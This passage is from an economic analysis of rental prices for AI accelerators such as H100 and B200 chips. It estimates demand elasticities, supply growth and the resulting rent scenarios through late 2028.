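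Both figures are probably too high, because usage was growing before prices fell. The dates also match poorly, and the surge in spending, which Flight measured with Ramp's data, didn't last beyond July.

Revenue at the two best-known laboratories is better evidence that demand can keep up with supply. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion. Anthropic's grew ninefold during 2025, before its surge in early 2026. Anthropic could also raise its prices. In July it launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5 (Tunguz, *There's not enough AI*).

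These laboratories can also grow by outbidding others. Epoch AI describes a case where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their use each year, while total capacity triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Meanwhile, every other customer could face rising rents even though the world was adding capacity faster than ever.

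Supply may not grow fast enough to prevent this. Amazon's Andy Jassy, quoted by Tunguz, expected the company to fall short of demand in both 2026 and 2027, and called existing demand for 2028 "striking". Jassy has an interest in reassuring shareholders about Amazon's spending, but Amazon had also sold most of its large blocks of capacity through 2027, which is stronger evidence of demand than his statements.

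Funding is the weak point in this case. Epoch AI expected yearly spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026. Once the largest laboratories use most of the world's capacity, they could keep quadrupling their computing only if that spending more than doubled every year. In June, Epoch AI also projected that capital spending at the five largest hyperscalers would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Less borrowing would support rents by slowing construction, but the same investors finance many of the tenants, so demand could fall too.

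Rents seem more likely to fall over five years or more, because high rents fund new factories and power stations as well as new clusters. The shortage could easily last through 2027, since most of that capacity cannot be ready in time.

### How a small gap between supply and demand moves rents

If customers want an amount of computation equal to *D* × *P*<sup>−*ε*</sup>, where *P* is the rent and *ε* the elasticity of demand, the rent has to settle where that amount equals the available capacity. When capacity cannot respond to the rent, the change over a year is

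new rent ÷ old rent = (demand growth ÷ supply growth)<sup>1/*ε*</sup>

Demand growth here means growth in the amount customers would rent at an unchanged price. Both growth figures are multiples, so a demand growth of 3 means that demand triples. The next table shows how the rent changes in that case.

| Elasticity of demand | Supply grows 2.5-fold | Supply grows 3.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +107% | −46% |
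| 0.5 | +44% | −27% |
| 1.0 | +20% | −14% |
| 1.2 | +16% | −12% |

A forecaster may correctly expect demand to triple but be unsure whether supply will grow 2.5-fold or 3.5-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, rents would rise by 44% in the first case and fall by 27% in the second. A higher elasticity would make both changes smaller without reversing either.

The formula can also be used to infer the gap between supply and demand growth from a change in price. At an elasticity of 0.5, demand had to outgrow supply by only 18% to produce the 38% rise in one-year H100 rents between October 2025 and March 2026. For the 43% fall before that, supply had to outgrow demand by about 15% a year. Because the world's capacity tripled in 2025 alone, a fairly small error in forecasting supply or demand was enough to get the direction of prices wrong.

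Suppliers add capacity when rents rise, but this takes time. If a 1% rise in rent increases capacity by *σ*% within the period, the exponent becomes 1/(*ε* + *σ*), and supply growth means the growth that would occur at an unchanged rent. If demand triples, supply would grow 2.5-fold at an unchanged rent, and *ε* is 0.5, then the rent rises by 44% when supply cannot respond, by 20% when *σ* is 0.5, and by 8% when *σ* is 2. The supply of ordinary servers is normally closer to the last case, which helps explain why their prices seldom jump, although they too jumped in 2026, when memory was short.

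### What elasticities have researchers measured?

No published estimate covers the rental of accelerators. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects three estimates for ordinary cloud machines. Two other studies use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy output from many AI models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that sell the same open-weight model, and *State of AI* (2026) compares different models.

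| Estimate | What customers were buying | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang, Lee and Zomaya | Amazon virtual machines in 2013 | 1.2 |
| A later cloud study | Virtual machines, in several groups | 0.63–0.94 |
| Brand and colleagues | Spot and on-demand virtual machines | About 0.5 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Tokens from rival sellers of the same model | 1.1 |
| *State of AI* | Tokens from different models | 0.05–0.07 |

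The lowest estimate is almost certainly wrong as a measure of demand. Better models cost more and attract more users, so a simple comparison of price and usage hides most of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues had the same problem. Their estimate was 0.55 when they ignored differences between models and about twice that when they compared sellers of the same model.

The higher elasticity estimate from Demirer and colleagues, 1.1, is too high for the market as a whole. When a customer moves to a cheaper seller of the same model, that seller's usage rises but total usage does not, and OpenRouter's software sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. The researchers conclude that total demand in the short run is much less elastic than this estimate implies, but that it may be more elastic over several years, because companies need time to find uses for cheaper AI.

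An elasticity of about 0.5 therefore seems reasonable over one year, and perhaps 1 or slightly more over several years. Demand for accelerators could also be less elastic than demand for AI output. If computing makes up half the price of a task, a 10% rise in rents raises that price by only 5%, and customers cut back half as much as they would if the full price rose 10%.

### How fast supply and demand are growing

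Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. In May it suggested that total capacity would grow two- to threefold a year if spending on AI kept rising by about 70%.

Chips add to supply only when they are running. Epoch AI estimates that the world had bought the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. Shortening the delay from two quarters to one would raise working capacity by a third without more chips. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, that would lower rental prices by 44%.

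Forecasts also need to measure supply and demand in the same unit. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computation grew 2.6-fold. If demand triples, the formula gives a 33% rise in rents when supply is measured in raw computation and a 57% fall when it is measured in capacity to run agents. The 57% fall would be wrong if demand were still measured in raw computation, because demand measured in agents' work would have more than tripled. Forecasts that take supply from one source and demand from another can easily make this mistake.

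Spending figures combine quantity and price, so they need to be corrected before they go into the formula. OpenAI's spending on computing has tripled each year, while the computing power it used grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so it paid roughly 25% less per unit each year. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would have wanted about 3.5 times as much computing power each year if the price had not changed. Anthropic's spending has quadrupled each year, but its recent bills include expensive short-term capacity, so 3.5-fold annual growth in demand at an unchanged price is plausible for both companies.

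The two companies probably use about a quarter of the world's capacity by now, since they have grown faster than the rest. If their demand grows 3.5-fold in a year, total demand still depends mostly on everyone else:

- It doubles if other customers' demand grows 1.5-fold.
- It grows 2.5-fold if theirs grows 2.2-fold.
- It triples if theirs grows 2.8-fold.

Other customers include Google's and Meta's internal projects, Chinese developers, companies running open-weight models and many small users. Published data on their combined demand is poor.

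### An illustration for late 2028

The next table illustrates how much future rents vary under different reasonable assumptions, and gives no probabilities. It starts from a B200 rent of $9.00 an hour, close to Ornn's price in late November 2026, and shows the rent two years later if growth rates are the same in both years. It assumes that the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and that supply responds by 0.5% for every 1% change in rent, which allows for new orders of chips but not for many new factories.

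| Demand growth per year | Supply grows 2-fold a year | Supply grows 2.5-fold a year | Supply grows 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $9.00 | $5.76 | $4.00 |
| 2.5-fold | $14.06 | $9.00 | $6.25 |
| 3-fold | $20.25 | $12.96 | $9.00 |

Rents range from $4 to $20, or from 56% below the starting rent to 125% above it. If supply could not respond to rents at all, the extremes would be $1.78 and $45.56. The highest figure is not a realistic forecast, because many tenants would give up long before rents reached it.

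Demand growth is the most important input. When supply grows 2.5-fold a year, lowering demand growth from threefold to twofold reduces the final rent from $12.96 to $5.76. Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 1.2 reduces it only to about $11.15, and has no effect when supply and demand grow at the same rate. Supply growth affects the formula's result as much as demand growth does, but it is easier to estimate a year ahead because chip makers publish their sales and buyers have to order long before delivery.

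The lower half of the range looks more likely, because the calculation starts from today's market without accounting for how profitable that market already is. At $9.00, owners would have good reason to keep building even if rents never rose again.

Contract prices also imply that rents will fall. In mid-July, according to Flight, short-term B200 rents were about 8% above the rate for a 36-month term. If the term rate is the average rent expected over those 36 months, that implies a steady decline of about 5% a year. The term rates were Silicon Data's estimates. The six-year price of a GB300 in the same month implied a steeper decline of about 22% a year. At these rates, a B200 rent of $9.00 would fall to about $8.10 or $5.50 by late 2028. Both sets of prices predate that autumn's jump in rents, which the parties to those contracts had not predicted either.
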